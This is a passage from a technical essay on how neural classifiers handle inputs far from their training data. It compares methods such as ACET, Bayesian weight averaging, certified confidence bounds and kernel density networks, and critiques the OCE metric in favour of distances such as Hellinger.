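Scaled noise is not a valid image, because most of its pixels are brighter than white. Hein and colleagues therefore also clipped the scaled images to the valid range. At a factor of 8.1, this sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum and produces an almost white picture with darker specks. The plain networks had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of these images for all four training sets. For the networks trained with ACET, the share was 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on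 SVHN. The SVHN network trained with ACET had an MMC of 0.100 on noise and 0.101 on altered noise, so its MMC on these inputs did not reveal its high confidence on many bright, speckled images.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

ACET changes what a network learns but does not remove the cause of the defect. Training normally produces one set of weights, although other sets would fit the data about as well. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) instead put a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on the trained values, and average the predictions over it. They set its width mainly with the Laplace approximation, which makes the distribution narrow in directions where changing the weights quickly worsens the fit and wide where changing them barely affects it.

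For two classes, confidence is then approximately the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), of

z = |f(x)| / √(1 + (π/8) · v(x))

Here f(x) is the difference between the two scores at the trained weights, and v(x) is the variance of that difference over the Gaussian. As an input moves outward, f and the standard deviation √v both grow in proportion to the input's distance, so their ratio tends to a constant and confidence tends to a value below 1.

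How far the limit falls below 1 depends on the variance. Suppose that scaling an input by α gives f = 4α and variance v = α². Confidence is 0.967 at α = 1 and rises to a limit of 0.998, so the theorem holds, but the model is still badly overconfident if it should be uncertain. If v is 100α² instead, the limit falls to 0.654, but confidence at α = 1 also falls, to 0.653, so the wider distribution removes much of the confidence near the data too. Kristiadi and colleagues discuss this trade-off and choose the width by rewarding both good predictions on held-out labelled data and uncertain predictions on uniform noise.

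The theorems cover only two classes, but the experiments also included more. In one experiment, Kristiadi and colleagues measured MMC on uniform noise multiplied by 2,000 for an ordinary network and for three versions with a Gaussian over the weights. One version used a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights. The other two covered all the layers, one with a diagonal Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent, and one with a "Kronecker" Gaussian, which keeps some of the correlations between them.

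| Training data | Lowest possible MMC | Ordinary network | Last layer only | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
| SVHN | 0.10 | 0.987 | 0.275 | 0.608 | 0.624 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.607 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.059 | 0.415 | 0.371 |

Kristiadi and colleagues overstate the results when they conclude that all the Bayesian methods perform well on far-away noise. The last-layer version did best on three datasets but failed almost completely on MNIST, where its AUROC was 0.096, meaning it was usually more confident on the noise than on real digits. The full-layer versions reduced MMC on every dataset but mostly left it near 0.6, six times the 0.1 that a uniform prediction over ten classes would give. The width was also chosen using uniform noise, so the test inputs differed from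 the tuning inputs only in scale.

With two classes, the last-layer method came much closer to the uniform value. For the two CIFAR-10 classes that are hardest to tell apart, it lowered MMC from 0.989 to 0.506 on noise scaled by 100, and from 0.963 to 0.764 on the real photographs. The most probable class stays the same in this setting, so accuracy didn't fall, but such a large drop in confidence on familiar images could well make the model underconfident on them.

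MMC and AUROC can respond very differently to the same method. For the ten-class CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer method cut MMC on house numbers from 0.625 to 0.459, while AUROC only rose from 0.958 to 0.964. Confidence on the CIFAR-10 test images also fell, from 0.971 to 0.928, and the ranking of the two sets hardly changed. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an MMC of 0.625 on house numbers here but 0.800 in the experiments of Hein and colleagues, and the figures of Dey and colleagues imply 0.97. Architecture and training recipe evidently matter a lot, so it is risky to compare MMC values across papers even when the datasets have the same names.

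### Making far-away confidence uniform

A follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021), traces the remaining overconfidence to the network's finite number of units. With finitely many ReLU units, the variance of the output grows with the square of the distance from the training data, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the score. Adding infinitely many units, spaced regularly along each input dimension, makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance.

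The infinitely many units don't have to be trained. Together they form a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, with mean zero and a known variance. For one input dimension the variance is s²|x|³/3, where s² is an adjustable constant, and for several dimensions it is the average of this expression over the dimensions. Kristiadi and colleagues add this process to the output of a trained Bayesian network. If the data are centred and scaled to lie near the origin, the added variance is tiny there. Far from the origin it dominates, so z shrinks in proportion to 1/√α. Using the same kind of approximation as before, they prove that confidence tends to exactly 1/K for any number of classes K.

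In the example with f = 4α and v = α², confidence without the correction rises to 0.998 and stays there. Adding 0.01α³ to the variance barely changes confidence at α = 1. Confidence is still 0.989 at α = 100, but falls to 0.654 at α = 10,000 and 0.516 at α = 1,000,000. A guarantee about the limit can therefore leave a wide zone of overconfidence, whose size depends on the added constant. Kristiadi and colleagues scaled real test images and found that confidence reached the uniform value at fairly small scaling factors. On MNIST, the confidence of the uncorrected last-layer method stayed far above that value.

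The basic correction has little effect on realistic OOD images, which lie too close to the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply it to the values inside the network's hidden layers, because an image whose pixels are close to the training data may be far from it in those layers. They tested this version as a detector by measuring the share of OOD images it accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. The best-tuned variant reduced this share from 24.8% to 3.6% on MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 24.2% on CIFAR-10. The tuning used additional noise images and slightly worsened calibration on the familiar data.

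### Adding a "none of these" class

The methods so far try to lower confidence towards 1/K, but methods with an extra class for outliers aim for high confidence in that class. Rashid and colleagues add such a class in a way that also works far from the data. The score of an ordinary class is a weighted sum of the values in the network's last hidden layer. For the extra class, they square those values first and allow only positive weights. As the hidden values grow, the squares outgrow any weighted sum of the unsquared values, so the extra class eventually has the highest score. They prove that a ReLU network with this addition assigns almost any input to the extra class once we scale the input up far enough.

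MMC then becomes ambiguous. Take the scores of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck, which give "cat" a probability of 0.844, and suppose the extra class has a score of 6. The probability of "none of these" is now 0.944, and "cat" falls to 0.047. There are at least three ways to compute the confidence for this input:

- The largest of all four probabilities is 0.944. On this definition a perfect model has an MMC of 1 on unknown classes, so high values are good.
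- The largest probability among the original three classes is 0.047. On this definition the ideal is 0, and 1/K is no longer the lower limit.
- If we remove the extra class and rescale the other three to add up to 1, "cat" returns to 0.844. The extra class has no effect on this value, and the original overconfidence is still there.

The middle definition seems the most useful for measuring a model's confidence in a known class, but its values can't be directly compared with the MMC of an ordinary network. Rashid and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting detection errors instead, using the probability of the extra class as the detector's score.

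Their far-away test multiplied random noise by 10,000 and measured the share each detector accepted at the threshold where it accepted 95% of familiar images. Their method, which uses the squares, accepted none of the noise with any of the five training sets. An ordinary extra class, without the squares, was erratic. With SVHN as the training data, it accepted 80% of the noise on average over five runs, with a large spread between runs. The squares made little difference on realistic images. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the average acceptance rate over six OOD sets was 6.0% with the squares and 5.7% without.

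### Certified bounds on confidence

All these guarantees concern the limit of infinite distance, whereas the altered noise on which CEDA failed was close to ordinary noise. Finding such an input proves that a network is overconfident, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it isn't, because a better search might succeed. To rule out high confidence, we need a certificate, which is an upper bound on confidence that holds for every point in some neighbourhood of an input.

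Meinke and Hein obtained such a bound from their model, which mixes a classifier's output with the uniform distribution according to estimated densities of familiar and unfamiliar data. For any input within a radius R of a given point, and with both sources equally likely beforehand, they prove that

confidence ≤ (1/K) · (1 + K·b) / (1 + b)

where b is an upper bound on the ratio of the familiar density to the unfamiliar one. To compute b, they assume that the input moves the full distance R towards the centre of every familiar Gaussian and away from the centre of every unfamiliar one at the same time. No real movement could do this, so the bound errs on the safe side. With ten classes it is 0.109 for b = 0.01 and 0.55 for b = 1.

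Meinke and Hein then drew noise images, chose a neighbourhood around each in which their own model's confidence provably stayed below 1.1/K, and searched these neighbourhoods for inputs that would fool other methods. Every other method failed on at least one dataset. However, the bound is low for noise because noise has a very low density under the familiar distribution, which makes b small. Near images that resemble the training data, b is large and the bound approaches 1, which makes it useless.

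*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) addresses such images by calculating bounds through the network with interval bound propagation. This method replaces each pixel value with an interval, for example from 0.49 to 0.51, and calculates the smallest and largest value that each unit in the first layer could produce. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest possible value is 1.9, from the largest a and the smallest b, and its smallest is 0.9, from the smallest a and the largest b. The resulting intervals are the input to the next layer, and the calculation is repeated for each layer up to the output.

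The last step bounds the difference between every pair of class scores, and softmax depends only on these differences. With ten classes, if no two scores differ by more than 1, confidence can't exceed 1/(1 + 9/e), or about 0.232.

The intervals tend to widen from layer to layer because the calculation lets each value take its worst case independently of the others. For an ordinary network, the resulting bounds would usually be too loose to be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to make the bounds small on a large collection of unrelated images. Early in training, the bounds can be several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary loss, so they minimize log(1 + u²/2) instead, where u is the largest bound on any difference between two scores.

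For CIFAR-10, the unrelated images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and some still showed CIFAR-10 classes after filtering. Forcing low confidence around those images also lowered confidence on familiar ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case penalty only to the images with the lowest bounds in each batch, such as the lowest 80%, and an ordinary confidence penalty to the rest.

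Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the result with a photograph of a chimpanzee from CIFAR-100. A plain CIFAR-10 network was overconfident on it, while a network trained with outlier exposure had low confidence. They then changed each pixel by at most 0.01, which is barely visible, and both the second network and the earlier model of Meinke and Hein became overconfident. A network trained with ACET still had low confidence, but without any guarantee. For their new method, with the 80% setting, they proved that no change of this size would raise the confidence above 0.227. The method hardly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10.

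Averaging such bounds over a set of test images gives an upper limit on the MMC that anyone could produce by altering those images within the permitted range. It would be useful to report this limit alongside the MMC, since a large gap between the two could mean that altered images might receive much higher confidence than the MMC shows, or that the bounds are loose. The limit applies only to the images in the set and to changes of the chosen size, which was 0.3 per pixel for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

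*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines certified bounds on confidence around OOD images with a correction for overconfidence far from the data, in one model. The bounds apply only near particular images, and guarantees about confidence infinitely far from the data still allow high confidence closer to it. The paper reports almost no loss in accuracy or in ordinary OOD detection.

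## The largest class prior as the chance level

If the correct output far from the training data is the class prior, the ideal MMC there is the largest class prior. An MMC of 0.5 is therefore ideal for two equally common classes. It is 0.4 too high for ten equally common classes, where the largest prior is 0.1, and 0.4 too low for two classes split 90:10, where the largest prior is 0.9. Dey and colleagues treat values near 0.5 as a sign of good calibration in their simulations, which makes sense because half of their simulated data belong to each class.

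The largest class prior is a chance level in the sense that it is the highest accuracy anyone can achieve without looking at the input. Someone who always names the more common of two classes split 90:10 is right 90% of the time, as long as the inputs come from the same population, so a confidence of 0.9 in that answer is calibrated. Other ways of guessing do worse. Tossing a fair coin gives an accuracy of 50%, and naming the common class at random nine times out of ten gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. With K balanced classes, all three strategies have an accuracy of 1/K, so it is only necessary to specify which kind of chance one means when the classes are unbalanced.

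High confidence on an OOD input is therefore not always overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes a well-calibrated model as one that is highly uncertain on OOD inputs. The class prior fits this description when the classes are balanced, but its entropy is only 0.47 bits for a 90:10 split and 0.08 bits for a 99:1 split, compared with 1 bit for a uniform output.

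### OOD calibration error

We could subtract the largest prior from MMC and use the difference as a measure of error. Dey and colleagues instead compare each input's confidence with the largest prior and then average the gaps, which gives the OOD calibration error (OCE). If c_1, …, c_n are the confidences on n OOD inputs and π is the largest prior,

OCE = (|c_1 − π| + … + |c_n − π|) / n

MMC − π is the average of the same differences with their signs kept. The absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values, so

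OCE ≥ |MMC − π|

The two sides are equal when no two differences have opposite signs. With balanced classes this is always true, because π is 1/K and confidence can't fall below 1/K. OCE is then MMC − 1/K.

With unbalanced classes the two can differ, and we can say by how much. For any number d, |d| equals d if d is positive and d + 2|d| if it is negative. Averaging over the inputs gives

OCE = (MMC − π) + 2s

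where s is the average shortfall, meaning the amount by which confidence falls below π, counted as zero for inputs where it doesn't. So OCE adds something to MMC only if some confidences are below the largest prior.

Dey and colleagues explain that they did not use ECE because it compares confidence with accuracy, and computing accuracy requires labels, which their OOD inputs lack. They regard ECE as a substitute for cases where the true posterior is unknown, whereas OCE assumes that the true prior is known.

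This convenience limits what OCE can show, because OCE doesn't use observed outcomes. ECE can reveal that a model's probabilities disagree with what happens, but OCE only measures how far the model's confidence is from a value the researchers chose beforehand, so it can't be evidence that the value was right. For instance, a good classifier of ten balanced classes would have a high OCE on slightly blurred photographs of dogs.

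A network can get an OCE of zero by always outputting the class prior, just as it can minimize MMC by always outputting 1/K. Such a model is also calibrated in-distribution, because its confidence equals its accuracy. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* similarly notes that a classifier that guesses at random can have an in-distribution calibration error of zero, so the aim is to reduce the error without losing much accuracy. OCE therefore needs to be reported together with accuracy.

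### Where the comparison misleads

OCE uses only the size of the largest probability, so it can miss a model that favours the wrong class. Suppose the prior is (0.7, 0.3) and the model outputs (0.3, 0.7) for every unfamiliar input. Its confidence equals the largest prior, 0.7, so OCE is 0 and MMC looks perfect, yet both probabilities are off by 0.4. This can't happen with balanced classes, where a confidence of 1/K forces all the probabilities to be equal. With three classes and a prior of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an output of (0.5, 0.5, 0) also has an OCE of 0, although it gives zero probability to a class that makes up a fifth of the data.

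Another weakness of MMC, which OCE doesn't share, is that confidences above and below the prior can cancel. If the model, with the same 70:30 prior, gives half of the inputs a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, MMC is 0.7, exactly the chance level. OCE is 0.2, because every confidence is 0.2 away from the prior. The formula above also gives 0.2, since the average shortfall is 0.1 and MMC − π is zero. For unbalanced classes, MMC alone therefore doesn't show whether the model reaches the chance level on each input or only on average.

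Random scatter in a model's outputs can also look like a consistent bias. Suppose there are two balanced classes, and the model's probabilities for the first class are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. They average 0.5, which is the prior. But confidence is the larger of the two class probabilities, so it is spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. MMC is therefore 0.6, and OCE is 0.1.

A model that always gave the first class a probability of 0.6 would have the same MMC and OCE as the scattered model. The two may be about equally bad for decisions about single inputs, because both are off by 0.1 on average, but they are not equally bad for estimating totals. The scattered model would estimate that about 500 of 1,000 unfamiliar inputs belong to the first class, while the other would estimate 600.

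With balanced classes, maximum confidence cannot fall below the chance level, so any noise in the outputs raises MMC. Noise may leave MMC unchanged if the classes are unbalanced. For example, if the largest class prior is 0.9 and the predicted probabilities for that class are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.0, that class always has the highest probability and MMC is exactly 0.9, while OCE is 0.05.

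Finally, OCE has different limits for overconfidence and underconfidence. When two classes are split 90:10, confidence can exceed the largest prior by at most 0.1 but can fall short of it by up to 0.4. A model that is certain about every unfamiliar input therefore gets a better OCE than one that gives both classes 0.5. This ranking may be the opposite of what a user wants. If the rare class is a dangerous disease, a model that is certain of the common class reports a 10% risk as zero, while the uniform model overstates it as 50%. For a 99:1 split the limits are 0.01 and 0.49, so overconfidence can barely affect OCE.

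The table gives both measures for six models, again with a 90:10 prior. Outputs list the common class first, and the last column is the average error in that class's probability.

| Output on unfamiliar inputs | MMC | OCE | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Always (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) on 80% of inputs, (0.5, 0.5) on the rest | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
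| Always (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The worst model in the table, which is always certain of the rare class, has a lower OCE than the uniform model. Researchers could partly fix this by reporting the average excess and the average shortfall separately, each divided by its maximum possible value. To detect confidence in the wrong class, they would have to compare all the predicted probabilities with the prior.

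### Which prior to use

All of this assumes that we know the prior, but there may be several candidates. Suppose 1% of card payments are fraudulent, and a bank removes most of the genuine payments from its classifier's training data so that both classes are equally common. If the classifier outputs the class shares in its training data when a payment is unfamiliar, its confidence is 0.5. Its OCE on such payments is 0 if we take the prior from the training data, and 0.49 if we take it from all card payments.

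The second figure is the relevant one for decisions about real payments, but the classifier is easy to correct before measuring anything. Bayes' rule gives the correction, which multiplies each class's probability by the class's real share, divides by its share in the training data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An output of (0.5, 0.5) then becomes 0.99 for "genuine" and 0.01 for "fraud", and an output of 0.9 for "fraud" becomes 0.083. The correction is valid if the resampling changed only how common each class is, not what its examples look like.

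Even the largest class's true share in deployment may be the wrong chance level for unfamiliar inputs. Fraudsters have a reason to try new methods, so perhaps 20% of the payments unlike anything in the training data are fraudulent. The chance level for those payments is then 0.8, and a model whose confidence returns to 0.99 is overconfident about them. To find this out, the bank would need labels for some unfamiliar payments, which OCE was supposed to make unnecessary.

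Dey and colleagues note that computing OCE requires the true prior. For tabular data, they sample the training rows to match the class proportions in the whole dataset. For images, they assume equal priors and sample the training images to match. This sampling matters for SVHN, because house numbers contain many more ones than nines.

An earlier version of the paper by Dey and colleagues calculated OCE using the prior estimated from the training data instead of the true prior. The difference is noticeable in small samples because their classifiers converge to the estimated prior. If a class has a true share of 0.7, its share among 100 random training rows will be off by about 0.04 on average. When OCE is calculated with the true prior, a model that converges exactly to the estimated one would therefore keep an OCE of about 0.04, however far the test points were from the training data. With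 10,000 rows, it would be about 0.004.

### Results on 45 tables

Dey and colleagues computed OCE for 45 tables from OpenML-CC18, a public collection of classification datasets, using test points from spheres around the data. They excluded tables with categorical columns or missing values, and one table on which their ordinary models did no better than chance. They repeated every experiment ten times.

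They started from two ordinary models, a neural network and a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. From each "parent" model they built a kernel density network (KDN) or kernel density forest (KDF), a version that relies on Gaussian bumps around the training data. For comparison, they also applied two standard corrections to the parents. Isotonic regression uses a step function that never decreases to replace a model's scores with frequencies observed in held-out labelled data. Sigmoid regression does the same with an S-shaped curve.

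KDN and KDF had similar or better accuracy than their parents on average, whereas the two standard corrections usually lowered it. In-distribution, all the methods improved on the parents' calibration by similar amounts. On the spheres, however, Dey and colleagues found that KDN and KDF greatly improved OCE, while the standard corrections failed completely.

The corrections' failure is unsurprising. A correction that never decreases as the score rises can't separate a familiar input from an unfamiliar one if the model gives both the same score. If a parent assigns 99% confidence to many familiar inputs and is usually right about them, the correction leaves those scores high, along with the score of any point on a distant sphere that gets the same confidence. The corrections were also fitted without any examples from the spheres.

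The tables show that KDN and KDF do what their designers intended, but the comparison was weak because Dey and colleagues had no other method for unfamiliar inputs to test them against. ACET, ODIN and outlier exposure were made for images, and the one method they found for tabular data only detects unfamiliar inputs and gives no class probabilities. KDN and KDF also approach the prior in the limit by construction, and OCE measures distance from the prior, so a low OCE is expected far enough from the data. The proof covers only the limit, so the useful finding is that KDN and KDF come close to the prior within five times the radius of the data.

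The size of the improvement is hard to judge because Dey and colleagues plot the median improvement relative to the parent, with the spread across the tables, rather than OCE itself. On a balanced two-class table OCE might fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and on a table with a 90:10 split from 0.1 to 0.01. Both are reductions of 90%, but the first model was far more misleading to begin with. Separate results for balanced and unbalanced tables would have been useful, because the problems with OCE described above mostly affect the unbalanced ones.

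### Results on images

For images, Dey and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. They applied the KDN method only to its last two layers. They then tested each network on the other two datasets and on images of random pixels, and averaged the results over five runs. The classes are balanced, so the MMC is the OCE in the table plus 0.1, or plus 0.01 for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

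| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary network | KDN | Isotonic | Sigmoid | ACET | ODIN | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
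| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

KDN had or tied for the lowest OCE in seven of the nine tests. ACET beat it in the other two, both of which used noise, roughly what ACET trains on. On real images, ACET's OCE was always higher than the ordinary network's. Dey and colleagues suggest that ACET and ODIN depend heavily on the architecture, the test sets and the unfamiliar images used in training, for which they kept the original choices.

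Outlier exposure came closest to KDN overall, and the two were nearly equal for the networks trained on SVHN. KDN's main advantage there is that it needs no unfamiliar images for training.

Even KDN's MMC is often noticeably above the chance level. When KDN is trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, its MMC is 0.24, while the prior is 0.1. When it is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, its MMC is 0.22, so at most 15% of the images can have a confidence of 0.9 or more. For the ordinary network, the limit is 59%.

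It is debatable whether KDN should reach the chance level on those images, because CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class and CIFAR-10 has a truck class.

Lowering OCE can also reduce accuracy on familiar data, and improving calibration on familiar data can raise OCE. KDN was 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks, which seems a modest loss. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, isotonic regression reduced ECE from 0.10 to 0.04 but raised OCE on CIFAR-10 images from 0.23 to 0.50.

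Dey and colleagues also tested two networks trained with versions of focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high probability. The basic version had an OCE of 0.31 on CIFAR-10 images after training on SVHN, better than the ordinary network's 0.40. But its accuracy on SVHN was only 60%, against 94% for the ordinary network, so its lower OCE may only reflect low confidence on all inputs.

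Dey and colleagues also measure MMC on the familiar images that each network gets wrong. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.76 for the ordinary network and 0.65 for KDN. They count this in KDN's favour, but the basic focal-loss network had an even lower value, 0.56, and was less accurate. This version of MMC also has no chance level. Suppose a model gives half its inputs a confidence of 1.0 and is always right about them, and gives the rest 0.8 and is right about 80% of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its MMC on the inputs it gets wrong is 0.8.

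### Good detection with a high OCE

The same experiments include AUROC, so we can check both how well each method separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones and how far its confidence is from the chance level. The table shows some results for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | OCE, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, noise | OCE, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
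| Isotonic regression | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| ODIN | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| KDN | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

On CIFAR-100 images, isotonic regression is slightly better than KDN at detection, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.95, but its average confidence on them is 0.57, while KDN's is 0.22. ODIN detects noise almost perfectly, but its OCE on noise is nearly twice that of the ordinary network. KDN had or tied for the highest AUROC in only four of the nine tests, so its lead is clearer in calibration than in detection.

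However, Dey and colleagues don't state which score they used to compute AUROC. For most of the methods it was probably confidence, but ODIN normally uses softmax at a very high temperature. If the temperature is 1,000 and one of ten classes has a score 20 above all the others, confidence is about 0.102 and OCE is about 0.002. The reported OCE of 0.53 must therefore come from probabilities at a much lower temperature. If the AUROC comes from ODIN's usual score, it and OCE measure different outputs, and the contrast between them is little evidence on whether one set of probabilities can be good for detection and badly calibrated. The comparison between isotonic regression and KDN doesn't have this problem, since neither method has a separate detection score.

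A good detector can also be turned into a model with a low OCE by outputting the class prior whenever the detector flags an input, a possibility Dey and colleagues raise. They report that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a false positive rate of 0.13 on CIFAR-100 images. On the usual definition, which sets the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images, the detector flags the other 87% of the CIFAR-100 images, and these would get exactly the prior. The accepted images can have a confidence at most 0.9 above the prior, so OCE would be no higher than 0.13 × 0.9, or about 0.12, which matches KDN without using Gaussian bumps. The same calculation gives at most 0.09 on SVHN and 0.15 on noise, where KDN has 0.01 and 0.03. The drawback is that 5% of the familiar images also get the prior.

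These figures need some caution because two of them seem inconsistent. For isotonic regression on noise, the false positive rate is 0.12 and the AUROC is 0.82. But a detector that accepts 95% of familiar images and only 12% of unfamiliar ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.88, or about 0.84. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the false positive rate is defined differently. The earlier version of the paper defines it at 95% precision rather than 95% recall.

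Dey and colleagues reply that a detector alone doesn't improve calibration on familiar data and that it treats all flagged inputs alike. KDN moves gradually from the class probabilities near the training data to the prior far away, so it can still use the evidence in an input just outside the data. But OCE can't measure this advantage, because its target for every OOD input is the prior, however close the input is to the data. A model that switches abruptly to the prior at the boundary therefore gets a better score than one that makes good use of the remaining evidence.

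## Hellinger distance from the true class probabilities

MMC and OCE use only the largest probability, so they can miss a model that is confident in the wrong class. Hellinger distance compares every class probability with the true one. If an input has the true posterior p_1, …, p_K and the model predicts q_1, …, q_K, the squared distance is

H² = 1 − [√(p_1·q_1) + … + √(p_K·q_K)]

The Hellinger distance H between two posteriors is the square root of half the sum of the squared differences between √p_k and √q_k, where p_k and q_k are the probabilities the posteriors assign to class k. It is 0 when the posteriors are identical and 1 when no class has a positive probability under both.

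Suppose the true class probabilities are (1, 0) and the model outputs (0.9, 0.1). Only the first class contributes to the sum, so H² = 1 − √0.9 ≈ 0.051 and H ≈ 0.227. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and the model outputs (0.6, 0.4), then H² = 1 − √0.3 − √0.2 ≈ 0.005 and H ≈ 0.071.

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, leave out the factor of one half, so their distance runs from 0 to √2. They add that some writers call the square of that distance the Hellinger distance. The first example could therefore be reported as 0.227, 0.320 or 0.103, so readers need the formula to interpret a reported value.

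The Hellinger distance detects the errors that OCE missed. If the earlier 90:10 prior is the right answer for an unfamiliar input, an output of (0.1, 0.9) has an OCE of 0 but a Hellinger distance of 0.632. The distance is 0.827 for a model that is certain of the rare class, 0.325 for a uniform output and 0.227 for a model that is certain of the common class. It ranks these four outputs in the same order as the average error in the probabilities does.

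### Total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between p_k and q_k. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of classes. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p_k · log(p_k/q_k).

| Truth | Prediction | Total variation | Hellinger distance | KL divergence |
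|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.227 | 0.105 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.227 | infinite |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.071 | infinite |

Hellinger distance gives extra weight to errors in small probabilities because the square root is steep near zero. The square root rises by 0.316 between 0 and 0.1, but only by 0.075 between 0.4 and 0.5. Predicting 0 for a 1% risk therefore counts as much as being off by 10 percentage points near the middle of the range. This weighting seems right if the 1% is a dangerous disease, and less so if the only decision is which class to name.

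Total variation is easier to relate to expected loss. If each class has a loss between 0 and 100, using the predicted posterior instead of the true one misjudges the expected loss by at most 100 times the total variation. *Laplace's method in Bayesian inverse problems* (2017) cites a similar bound for Hellinger distance that needs only the average squared loss under each distribution, so the losses don't need an upper limit.

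Each of the two distances limits the other, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes. With the scaling used here,

H² ≤ total variation ≤ H·√(2 − H²)

*Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013) gives the upper bound in an equivalent form, but defines total variation as twice the usual value. Under the usual definition, a Hellinger distance of 0.3 is compatible with any total variation from 0.09 to 0.41, though with only two classes the lower end rises to 0.17.

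KL divergence is infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to a class that can occur. A random forest does this if all its trees give the same class a probability of 1, and a single such input makes the average over a whole test set infinite. Hellinger distance can't exceed 1 on any input, so one input can't dominate the average like this. But it hardly distinguishes a very small probability from zero. If the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, a model that gives the rare class a probability of 0.0001 has a distance of 0.064, and a model that gives it zero probability has a distance of 0.071.

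KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, as the first and third rows of the table show. Hellinger distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so a model's distance from the truth is at most its distance from a second model plus the second model's distance from the truth. Gibbs and Su point out that the squared distance doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

### Averaging over inputs

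For a whole test set it is still better to average the squared distance, because the result is itself a squared Hellinger distance. Let m(x) be the probability of drawing input x. Multiplying it by the true posterior gives the true joint distribution of inputs and classes, and multiplying it by the predicted posterior gives the model's version. The squared distance between the two is

1 − Σ_x Σ_k √(m(x)·p_k(x) · m(x)·q_k(x)) = 1 − Σ_x m(x) · Σ_k √(p_k(x)·q_k(x))

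Both distributions contain the same factor m(x), so m(x) comes out of the square root. The right-hand side is the average of H² over the inputs.

The unsquared distance doesn't average in this way. If half the inputs are like the first example above and half like the second, the average of H² is 0.028, so the distance between the joint distributions is 0.168. The average of H is 0.149. The average of H is never larger than the distance between the joint distributions, and equals it only if H is the same on all inputs.

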